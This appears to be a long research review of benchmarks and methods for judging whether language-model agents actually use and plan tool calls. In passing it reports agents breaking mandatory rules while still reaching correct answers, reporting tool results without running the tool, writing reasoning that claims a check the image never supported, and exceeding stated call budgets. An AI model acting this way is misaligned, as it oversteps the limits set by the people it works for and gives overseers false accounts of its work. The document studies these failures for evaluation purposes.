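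**The model may rebuild the deleted reasoning.** The tool results usually remain in the conversation, and if they don't contain enough, the model can make more calls. On one Berkeley task, Qwen3-8B made 6 calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, and succeeded both times. On another task, it needed only one extra call. A single pair of runs is weak evidence because models vary from run to run, but Li, Jia and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B also made more calls overall after deletion. The checker didn't penalise extra calls, but with a limit of 20, the model would clearly have failed the first task without its earlier reasoning.

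Scores don't always reflect other changes in behaviour either. When R1-Distill-14B lost the reasoning from the first part of each conversation, the share of conversations in which it repeated an identical call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%. In one of these conversations, it listed the same directory 418 times. Its success rate also rose, from 0.9% to 3.1%.

**The model may reason without writing.** A language model does a lot of computation before it produces each word, and it may make some of its decisions during that computation. If so, deleting the written reasoning doesn't remove all of the model's reasoning.

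### Reading a decision before the model writes

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it runs. If x is the list of these numbers at one layer of the model, the probe estimates the probability of a tool call as

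p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where w is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe took its reading after the model had processed the request but before it had written any reasoning.

The researchers measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model goes on to call a tool than to a random case in which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of them.

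A probe can succeed without having found a decision. The request itself often shows whether any of the tools is suitable, and the probe might be picking up on that. So Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried to change the decision. They averaged the internal numbers for cases with a call (μ₁) and without one (μ₀), then added a multiple of the difference while the model ran:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

h is the model's original internal state, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A push of similar size derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

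The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B originally wrote that it couldn't play music. After the push towards a tool call, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

Sun and colleagues found a related signal in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe predicted whether a model needed a tool, which they defined as failing the task without one. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, again before the model had written anything.

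They then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, which stated either that the model could solve the problem directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. In most cases, it gave a better balance of accuracy and calls than asking the model to reason in writing about whether it needed a tool.

Both studies mainly concern whether to use a tool at all. Choosing among several possible calls after reading an unexpected result is harder, and neither study shows that models can do that without written reasoning. Written reasoning may also change some decisions. In the work by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the probe's readings before the reasoning and at its end matched a little over 80% of the time.

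Still, the findings limit what researchers can conclude from removing a model's reasoning between calls. A model that reads each result before its next call can respond to that result even if all its reasoning is removed. Full-horizon planning prevents this by withholding the results until the model has committed to its calls.

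## Audits of tool-use records: correct answers with faulty tool use

Evaluators can also check whether a model uses its tools' results by reading its trajectories, or by changing a result and seeing whether the answer changes. Both methods reveal faults in runs that end with the right answer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a mandatory rule on the way.

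Some of these faults do no visible harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines trajectories with perfect scores on τ²-bench and reports 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling the required calculator. In one, the agent correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507.

Other faults occur in the reasoning between calls. Suppose a tracking tool shows that a late delivery is at customs. If the model tells the customer that the courier has it, it has failed to use the result. If the model reports the location correctly but then looks up the driver's route instead of the customs form, it has failed to plan the next call. A benchmark can detect one of these failures without detecting the other.

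### Tool results that contradict memory

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns an invented value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. For example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 when the model's training data suggest about $180. If the tool returned the learned price, a model could ignore the tool's output and still answer correctly, and a scorer that checked only the answer would miss the fault.

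Each task has two steps. The model sees the question and the tools, and decides whether to make a call. If it does, it receives the invented value and has to write its answer without calling anything else. A set of rules and two language-model judges then classify the response by majority vote. There are four types of tool-use failure:

- **Skipped call:** the model doesn't call the tool it needs.
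- **Ignored result:** it calls the tool but doesn't use the value.
- **Invented content:** it adds details that the tool didn't return.
- **Needless call:** it calls a tool on one of the 250 control tasks, which it should answer from general knowledge.

The table shows five of the models. The needless-calls column gives percentages of the control tasks, and the other columns give percentages of the tasks that need a tool.

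| Model | Correct use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Invented content | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest score of all 19 models, so the benchmark is not saturated. Most of its failures were skipped calls. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini scored almost the same, but GPT-5.4-mini ignored results about eight times as often.

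The figures for skipped calls probably include other errors, because the judges' instructions also count refusals and calls to a tool other than the expected one as skipped calls. The labels are also uncertain, since the two judges together overruled the rules in 8.4% of cases.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model distrusts a tool when it should. The finance prompt tells models to report the tool's value even if it contradicts what they remember. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results, and they adopted false web-search results 68.0% of the time on average. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared faithful, misleading and absent results while keeping everything else the same, and found that an agent can do worse with persistently misleading results than with none.

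Each task in ToolFailBench allows only one round of calls, so a high score is evidence that a model uses tool results, but not that it can plan the next call.

### Replacing what a tool returns

It is easy to see in a trajectory that a model skipped a call, but harder to tell whether a call it made affected its answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six open models that can zoom in on part of an image. Zooming is an information-only tool, because it returns a crop and leaves the original image unchanged. The models answered questions from five benchmarks that require attention to fine detail.

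Wang and colleagues made three comparisons:

- They turned the tool off and measured the change in accuracy. On V*, a benchmark with 191 questions, zooming added between 0 and 6.9 points.
- They replaced every crop with a random part of the same image while the model was working.
- They replaced a single crop and kept everything before it the same.

DeepEyes made about one call per question on V*, but replacing every crop with a random one barely changed its score, which went from 83.3% to 83.8%. The same replacement cut Mini-o3's score from 87.8% to 23.6%. Mini-o3 often identified a crop as wrong and requested another, so its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12. When Wang and colleagues made it answer at the limit, it still scored only 36.6%. Mini-o3 clearly used the results to choose its next call, but it often failed to stop when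 more calls weren't helping.

A score can also barely change simply because the model rarely uses the tool. Thyme lost only one point when random crops replaced its own, but it used the tool about once in ten questions.

The comparison with a single replaced crop separates the effect of the image from the effect of making a call. Let g be the probability the model gives to the right option minus the probability it gives to the most likely wrong one. Then

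visual evidence gain = g after the real crop − g after a random crop

The model's earlier text and its call are identical whether it receives the real crop or a random one, so only the image can cause a difference in g. For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. Most of the increase therefore came from making the call, and the content of the image added only 0.053.

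Wang and colleagues used this measure to sort the trajectories of four models on V* into groups:

- In "Calling Without Looking", no crop had a gain of at least 0.01, or g was already above 0.95 before the first call.
- In "Looking Without Planning", a crop did help, but the model kept calling after g had passed 0.95 or ran into the limit on calls.
- In "Calibrated" trajectories, the model used the results properly.

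| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Points gained from zooming | Points from Calibrated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | 5.5 | 3.3 |

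The models used tool results properly in 7.9% to 45.0% of trajectories, and these trajectories produced most of the improvement in accuracy. In about 58% of the "Calling Without Looking" trajectories, the model had reached its final answer in its reasoning before the call, compared with about 28% of the "Calibrated" trajectories.

But "Calling Without Looking" is a broader group than its name suggests. It can include trajectories where a model is nearly certain of the right answer and zooms in as a sensible check. It also includes trajectories where every crop pushes the model towards a wrong answer, because the gains are negative even though the results did affect the answer. The audit covers only small models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only one kind of tool.

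### What calling a tool costs

Zooming at least did little harm on V*. In other settings, a model with tools can do much worse than the same model without them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They measured it by adding one part of tool use at a time:

1. The model reasons without tools.
2. The prompt changes to the format used for tool calls, but there are still no tools.
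3. The model can make calls, but the tools return nothing useful.
4. The tools work.

The difference in accuracy between each condition and the one before it gives the loss from the prompt format, the loss from the calling protocol and the gain from running the tool. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics problems with a calculator, and on HotpotQA questions with tools for searching and comparing text. They added distracting text to both sets of questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

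| Task and model | Prompt format | Calling protocol | Working tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

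On the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% without tools and 76.6% with a working calculator. The models did better with a working calculator than with a useless one, but mostly on problems that they could solve without tools. Of the problems that a model solved with the working calculator but failed with the useless one, it solved between 90% and 95% without tools.

The split between the loss from the protocol and the gain from the tools is less certain than the total. A calculator that returns nothing useful may cause errors that a working one would not, so some of the loss attributed to the protocol may come from the broken tool. The models also had the relevant facts in the prompt. If only the tools could supply those facts, a model without tools would do much worse, and the gain from using them might more than make up for the loss from the protocol.

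The experiment also shows that it is hard to diagnose a failure from the trajectory alone. In 63 of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong answers to mathematics problems, the trajectory showed a coherent but incorrect plan, yet the model had solved 73% of those problems without tools. The apparent planning failures often occurred only when the model had to use the tool-calling format or protocol.

Some of the errors occurred because the model stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues added a small classifier that could make the model take another step with its tools before answering. On a held-out set of mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. A test of how well the model reads each tool result could easily miss this failure to plan another call.

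### Comparing a trajectory with a reference

When a benchmark has a reference trajectory for each task, software can compare the model's calls with it. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has such references for 5,670 requests, using 1,228 tools from areas such as travel, finance and music.

For requests with independent calls, a language model wrote a set of calls, then a request to match them. Each request has a direct version and an indirect one, which might ask for hotels with a "good record" rather than hotels sorted by review score. For chains of dependent calls, He and colleagues mapped which tools' outputs could be inputs to other tools. They chose sensible chains by hand, and a language model filled in the details and wrote the requests. Automatic checks and human reviewers then looked for errors.

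The main trajectory scores are:

- **Exact match:** whether the model called exactly the tools in the reference.
- **Inclusion:** the share of the reference tools that it called.
- **Usage:** whether the inputs match those in the reference.

For tasks without a reference, a language-model judge rates how well the trajectory would satisfy the request. The benchmark also scores the final answer, and this score can differ widely from the exact-match score. On indirect requests, GPT-5-mini matched the reference tools exactly in 15.5% of cases but answered correctly in 38.0%, so it must have answered at least 22.5% of these requests correctly with a different set of tools.

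That doesn't mean its tool use was faulty in all those cases. The model may have made a harmless extra call, found another valid route or remembered the answer. He and colleagues removed tools with the same function to reduce alternatives, but exact matching still can't distinguish a good alternative from a mistake that happened to lead to the correct answer.

A higher exact-match score can come with lower answer accuracy. When Claude 4 used ReAct on the indirect requests, its exact-match score rose from 44.5% to 46.3%, while its answer accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.8%.

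TRAJECT-Bench is good at locating certain errors, such as confusing Spotify's search tool with YouTube Music's, but it reveals less about reasoning between calls. In its chains, later calls depend on data from earlier ones, but the reference fixes every tool in advance, so a model could match it perfectly by planning the whole sequence before the first call. Claude 4's exact-match score was 84.6% on direct requests with independent calls and 81.9% on chains, a small drop that fits this explanation.

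### Scoring a trajectory without a reference

Writing down every valid trajectory is rarely practical. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, avoid the problem with TRACE, a method that needs no reference. It records each call, its input and its result in an "evidence bank", and a language-model judge uses this to give three scores:

- **Efficiency** is the share of the collected results that the model needed for its answer. TRACE's main analysis calculates it only for correct answers.
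- **Hallucination** measures how often the model's written thoughts contain something that earlier results don't support. Even a correct fact from memory counts.
- **Adaptivity** is the share of tool failures after which the model acknowledges the problem and tries a sensible alternative.

On the Vienna trip, a model that looks up all nine prices would have an efficiency of 7/9, or about 0.78, because it doesn't need the two Naples fares. A model that skips those fares would score 1, so efficiency can distinguish two models that give the same answer.

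However, the judge scores tool calls with hindsight. If a model investigating a late delivery checks for a strike and finds none, the check can lower the score even though it may have been sensible. An efficient trajectory also doesn't prove that the model reasoned between calls, since it may have made a good plan at the start.

Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on 761 trajectories from the GTA benchmark. They used GPT-4o to reorder the calls in reference trajectories to create valid alternatives, then insert unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and responses to failed tools. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TRACE correctly labelled 94.2% of steps for efficiency, compared with 81.5% without the evidence bank. With the small Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the figures were 70.5% and 55.7%.

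TRACE also gave high scores to correct, efficient trajectories that differed only in the order of their calls, with an average efficiency score of 96.9% when GPT-4.1 was the judge. PIPA, an older method that checks whether each step is consistent with those before it, averaged 84.0%. But all the alternative trajectories used the same tools, so this test doesn't show how TRACE would score a completely different route. The faults that GPT-4o inserted may also be easier to find than those that models make naturally.

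Kim and colleagues applied TRACE to working agents. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B all had an overall accuracy of 52% to 53%, and their adaptivity scores were 0.81, 0.63 and 0.80 respectively. This suggests that o3-mini recovered less well from failed tools, but its scores could be based on as few as 22 failures, and they ranged from 0.55 to 0.68 across individual judges.

### When judges miss the fault

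Judges are least reliable on trajectories that end with a correct answer, where trajectory scoring would be most useful. According to research cited in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), judges found only 45% of the defects in these trajectories. Asking the same judge again may not help, because in the paper's own tests on τ²-bench, judges agreed with themselves 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

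According to *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge may choose the longer of two trajectories even if the extra steps add nothing, fail to flag a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or miss a wrong input. To measure such errors, *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses trajectories whose faults are known by construction, so any fault a judge reports in a clean trajectory is a false alarm.

If the tools always return the same result for the same input, researchers can often check tool use without a judge. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) recomputes what each tool should have returned, then checks the calls, their inputs and the values in the answer. This can catch an agent that reports a tool's result without having run the tool.

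Rerunning calls can also show where a wrong answer came from. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* reruns all 11,007 calls that agents made to a chemistry simulator while answering multiple-choice questions. When the simulator's long reports did not appear in full in the conversation, the agents computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often, because they failed to use the results of correct calls.

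### What written reasoning leaves out

A trajectory includes the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not have produced the answer. In one test by Wang and colleagues, DeepEyes had to name the material of a glove and called its zoom tool. It received an image of random noise, but still wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material that matches the appearance of rubber". A judge who read only the text would think the model had checked the material in the zoomed image.

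In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, models adopted corrupted tool results at high rates, although some questioned a corrupted result in their reasoning or stated the correct answer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore describes its example trajectories as evidence of where agents visibly fail, not of the cognitive causes.

Changing a tool's result gives better evidence of how a model uses it than reading the tool-use record. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) gave six models a tool for reading patient records and altered some of the records. All six made between 7.0 and 8.3 calls per case and retrieved the same information, but they differed in how well their answers responded to the changes. The best model scored 0.273 on this measure, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.050.

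The same method could test how a model plans its next call. If researchers changed the tracking result from "at customs" to "with the courier", a model that reasons between calls should look up the driver's route instead of the customs form. Checking only the final answer could miss a failure to adjust, because a model that always looks up both would also answer correctly.

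## Logic-puzzle environments: choosing which question to ask

Researchers can judge a model's next call more easily when they can calculate what the model could already have worked out. Logic puzzles make this possible because a program can list every solution that fits the known facts. ZebraArena uses such puzzles to measure how well a model chooses its questions.

A zebra puzzle describes a row of houses. Each house has one value for each attribute, such as owner, pet or drink, and no two houses share a value. The clues allow exactly one solution.

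Zhao and colleagues took puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark and withheld between one and half of the clues. The model can make up for the missing clues by asking two kinds of yes-or-no question. A fact question asks whether a value belongs to a particular house, and a relation question asks how two values relate, for example whether Eric lives next to the cat. Both kinds only return information. The main experiment covered 2,251 puzzles and did not limit the number of calls.

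### A puzzle with three houses

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. One has a cat, one a dog and one a fish. The model receives three clues:

- Ann lives somewhere to the left of Ben.
- The cat lives somewhere to the left of the dog.
- Cora does not own the fish.

A fourth clue, that Ann owns the dog, is missing. Six solutions fit the first three:

| Solution | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
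|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, cat | Ben, fish | Cora, dog |
| 2 | Ann, fish | Ben, cat | Cora, dog |
| 3 | Ann, cat | Cora, dog | Ben, fish |
| 4 | Ann, fish | Cora, cat | Ben, dog |
| 5 | Cora, cat | Ann, dog | Ben, fish |
| 6 | Cora, cat | Ann, fish | Ben, dog |

Solution 5 is the right one. A careful model might proceed like this:

1. It asks whether Cora owns the dog. The answer is "no", which leaves solutions 4, 5 and 6.
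2. It asks whether Ann owns the dog. The answer is "yes", which leaves only solution 5.

The information gain of a call measures how much it shrinks the set of possible solutions:

information gain = log₂(solutions before / solutions after)

Information gain is measured in bits, and halving the set of remaining candidates gains one bit. The first question gains log₂(6/3) = 1 bit and the second gains log₂(3/1) ≈ 1.58 bits. A call that rules nothing out gains 0 bits. Zhao and colleagues describe a call as "effective" if it rules out at least one candidate.

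The paper defines K\* as the number of withheld clues and treats it as the optimal number of calls. The inefficiency ratio is the number of calls divided by K\*. Here K\* is 1 and the model made two calls, so its ratio is 2, meaning it made 100% more calls than the supposed optimum.

### Scores on ZebraArena

The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved when it could ask both kinds of question. The last column gives the percentage of large puzzles with six missing clues on which the model made fewer than K\* valid calls.

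| Model | Medium, 1 clue missing | Medium, 4 missing | Large, 1 missing | Large, 6 missing | Fewer than K\* calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.2 | 98.8 | 90.8 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79.7 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 65.9 | 81.6 | 21.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 45.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.5 | 32.4 | 40.8 | 16.5 | 49.6 |
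| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reach only 60% on hard instances. But in the detailed results, GPT-5 never falls below 93% on large puzzles, while Gemini ranges from 22% to 82%.

GPT-5 solved about 98% of all the large puzzles, Qwen3-235B 60% and Llama 2%. But the two best models are already close to 100%, and all seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so accuracy on these puzzles probably can't distinguish today's leading models.

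Some failures came from answering too soon. Of 152 large puzzles with one missing clue, GPT-5 made no valid call on nine and solved three of those. GPT-OSS-120B made no valid call on 46% of small puzzles with one missing clue, yet its scores imply that it solved nearly half of them. A guess is often right when only two or three solutions remain.

Stopping early doesn't explain all the failures. On large puzzles with six missing clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none when it made too few calls, but it solved only about 34% even when it made enough.

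GPT-5 was accurate but made many more calls than K\*. The excess is 70% to 270% in the abstract, but in the detailed results it ranges from 51% on the easiest small puzzles to 391% on large puzzles with four missing clues. GPT-5-mini was almost as accurate with fewer calls. On large puzzles with six missing clues, it averaged 16.3 calls, compared with 26.6 for GPT-5.

The kind of question also mattered. On medium puzzles with four missing clues, Qwen3-235B solved 81.5% when it could ask only about facts and 35.8% when it could ask only about relations. A relation usually takes more deduction to use. GPT-5 solved at least 99% either way, and needed fewer calls with relations (10.0) than with facts (12.6).

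### Why K\* is not the optimum

In the three-house puzzle, a model could reach K\* by first asking whether Ann owns the dog, but it doesn't know which clue is missing. If the six solutions are equally likely, the answer will be "no" five times out of six, leaving five solutions. The question gains 0.65 bits on average, while asking whether Cora owns the dog always gains one bit. Asking about Cora is the better first choice, but it gives a worse inefficiency ratio in this case because the answer about Ann happens to be "yes".

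When the solutions are equally likely, a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information on average. Two answers can distinguish only four cases, so a model facing six solutions may need three calls, and even the best strategy takes an average of 2.67. If the optimum is counted as one call, a model using that strategy would appear to make 167% more calls than the optimum.

A model can also solve a puzzle in fewer than K\* calls. Suppose the puzzle's author had replaced the missing clue with two others, that Cora does not own the dog and that Ben owns the fish. Withholding both would leave the same six solutions, and supplying both would still leave only solution 5. K\* would then be 2, but the same lucky question about Ann's dog would still solve the puzzle in one call. K\* depends on how the author divided the information into clues, which the model can't see.

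In the published results, when GPT-5 could ask only relation questions, it made fewer than two valid calls on about six of the medium puzzles with two missing clues, and solved all of them. It may have guessed some of the answers, but the chance of guessing correctly between two solutions six times in a row is only 1 in 64.

A better baseline is log₂ of the number of possible solutions at the start, which is 2.58 for the three-house puzzle. *Game of Thought* (2026) uses this baseline for models that ask questions to identify a disease or a fault. Its methods needed about two or three more turns than the baseline in the worst case, because the models couldn't always find questions that split the possibilities in half.

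The ZebraArena results allow a rough estimate of this baseline. On medium puzzles with four missing clues, GPT-5-mini's average information gain was 0.613 per call over 8.4 calls, or about 5.1 in total. The paper's figures appear to use natural logarithms, in which halving the set gives a gain of 0.69, so the total would be roughly 7 bits. An ideal questioner would then need at least seven calls on average instead of four. GPT-5-mini's calls would be about 20% above the minimum, not 110%, and GPT-5's 14.9 calls would be about twice the minimum, not nearly four times. Even if the figures are already in bits, the minimum would be above four.

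The number of effective calls is further evidence that much of the reported inefficiency comes from the choice of K\* as the baseline. On large puzzles with six missing clues, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both averaged 13.1 effective calls, more than twice K\*. GPT-5 did waste its other 13.5 calls, which ruled nothing out.

Counting bits also has a weakness, because information can reduce uncertainty without affecting the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) therefore values a hidden fact by how much knowing it improves the decision, and uses hidden facts that don't improve the decision as controls. In a zebra puzzle, the answer is the whole grid, so all information that reduces uncertainty about the grid is useful. On the Vienna trip, learning the two unneeded Naples fares would reduce uncertainty considerably without improving the decision.

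### Budgets that are too tight

Zhao and colleagues also gave each model a budget of calls, which it could exceed. After each turn, the model saw how many calls remained. The "tight" budget was K\*, and the "normal" budget was about the average number of calls the model had made without a budget. This table gives accuracy on medium puzzles with four missing clues, followed by the average number of calls.

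| Model | No budget | Budget of 4 | Normal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% (14.9) | 97.7% (7.5) | 100.0% (8.5 of 15) |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.8% (8.4) | 94.2% (7.4) | 98.3% (7.8 of 9) |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% (8.9) | 16.2% (4.1) | 66.5% (7.8 of 9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% (7.2) | 12.1% (3.4) | 50.9% (6.7 of 8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% (15.3) | 14.5% (4.6) | 50.0% (13.0 of 15) |

The models that kept their accuracy under the tight call limit did so by exceeding it. GPT-5 made nearly twice as many calls as allowed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within the limit and its accuracy fell by more than 50 points.

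Zhao and colleagues consider the tight budget sufficient in theory, and call the wider pattern of underused budgets "budget anxiety". But if a typical puzzle starts with about 7 bits of uncertainty, it has around 128 possible solutions. Four yes-or-no answers can sort these into at most 16 groups, so even a perfect questioner would be right at most 12.5% of the time, which is close to what the obedient models scored. The comparison is rough because puzzles vary in size, but it suggests that the budget itself caused much of the loss.

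Under the normal budget, GPT-5 was told it had a limit of 15 calls, about its usual number. This alone cut its average to 8.5 without reducing its accuracy. It could evidently choose questions much more efficiently than it had in the main experiment, where there was no penalty for extra calls.

Prices also changed how many questions the model asked. When fact questions cost 20 times as much as relation questions, Qwen3-235B asked 3.9 fact questions per puzzle instead of 7.4, and its accuracy on medium puzzles with four missing clues fell from 65.3% to 53.2%. When all questions were free, its accuracy was 78.0%. A low score under a price or a budget can therefore mean that the model skipped calls it needed to make.

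### Whether the puzzles require reasoning between calls

A model with unlimited calls could solve any ZebraArena puzzle without deducing anything from the clues, by asking about every value in every house. With N houses and M attributes, it needs at most (N − 1)² × M fact questions, because the last house and the last value of each attribute follow by elimination. That is 8 questions for the three-house puzzle and 150 for one with six houses and six attributes.

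A shorter list can also work if the model first deduces which solutions remain. For the three-house puzzle, these three questions always identify the solution, even if the model writes them all in advance:

- Does Cora own the dog?
- Is the fish in house 1?
- Is the fish in house 2?

In the small puzzle, choosing each question after seeing the previous answer lowers the average number of calls only from 3 to 2.67, a much smaller reduction than in the parcel example, where it cut seven calls to three. The hard part is deducing what is still uncertain, which the model can do before its first call. Adapting the questions may help more in larger puzzles, but Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their models with models that had to choose all their questions in advance. High accuracy on ZebraArena is therefore good evidence that a model can deduce, but weaker evidence that it can reason between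 calls.

A guessing game gives more direct evidence. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026), a model had to identify one of 40 large cities by asking another model up to 30 yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-8B won 94% of its games with written reasoning switched on and 8% with it switched off. The model has no clues to work through before the first answer, so most of the useful reasoning has to take place between questions. It could not call a tool, but its task was much the same as choosing inputs for an information-only tool.

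### Combining history with new evidence

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a task in which each step has one correct continuation. A model can find it reliably only by combining earlier findings with new data.

The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term has a switch and a short list of bits. A term fires on a row of data if its switch is on and all its listed bits are 1 in that row. The row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms fire and 0 otherwise.

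At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and 32 new rows. In these rows, the next term's switch is always on and the switches of all later terms are off, so

label = known terms ⊕ next term

where "known terms" is 1 if an odd number of them fire, and ⊕ gives 1 when its two sides differ. The model can work out the first part from the history and remove it from the label.

In a reduced version with four bits, suppose the only known term names bits 1 and 2, and the next term also names two bits:

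| Known term's switch | Bits 1 to 4 | Label | Known term | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next term fires on both rows, so both of its bits must be 1 in each row. Only bits 2 and 3 qualify. A model that ignored the history would infer from the first label, 0, that the next term had not fired.

In the real test, each term names three of 12 bits, which gives 220 possibilities and a 0.45% chance of guessing correctly. The table shows how often two frontier models found the next term, with and without a tool for running code.

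| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tool | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tool | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with code ended in server errors. Without the tool, both models did about as well as guessing when the history was long, although a simple procedure can always find the answer.

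The improvement came from running the code, not just from writing it. In a follow-up with two small Qwen3 models, Koplow and colleagues let each model solve one step with code, then turned the tool off for the next step. The model could still see its successful program and had three chances to revise its answer. Neither model got more than 0.4% right.

Everything the model needed was in the prompt, so the tool only did the long calculation that the model couldn't do reliably in text. A benchmark can thus require careful use of earlier results and still become almost trivial when the model can write a program to process them. Koplow and colleagues also supply the correct history at each step and choose the new data themselves, so the model never has to decide what to look up. Galanti (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, cautions that the benchmark is deliberately narrow and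 doesn't show how often models fail in this way on messier interactive tasks.

### Tools that return ready-made reasoning

An information-only tool can also do some of the model's reasoning. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Bridges, a puzzle in which the player draws bridges between numbered islands so that all of them are connected. Each island must have as many bridges as its number, and bridges can't cross.

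DeepSeek V3.2 attempted 50 hard puzzles with different sets of tools:

| Tools | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Make a move, draw the board | 26% |
| The same, plus a state summary | 42% |
| The same, plus a list of legal moves | 44% |
| The same, plus a list of connected groups | 48% |
| Full set, with possible links between groups | 50% |
| Make a move and state summary, no drawing | 46% |

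The drawing and the state summary describe the same board. The model has to find an island in the drawing, count its bridges in four directions and subtract to learn that it needs one more. The summary gives the number of bridges each island still needs. Adding the summary raised the score from 26% to 42%, although no tool suggested a move.

That is a difference of only eight puzzles out of 50, and the experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle. With only moves and drawings, the model did worse than with no tools. It requested the drawing 12.5 times per puzzle and often got stuck in cycles of trial and error.

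A solver can take over even more of the work. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had models translate complete zebra puzzles into tool calls, one per clue. An ordinary program then found the solution, or reported that the translated clues allowed no solution or several. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 84.9%, and from 0% to 51.5% on the largest puzzles in ZebraLogic. But a version trained to follow instructions scored about 66% with or without the solver, and a version trained for long reasoning fell from 27.5% to 10.3%, perhaps because each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens.

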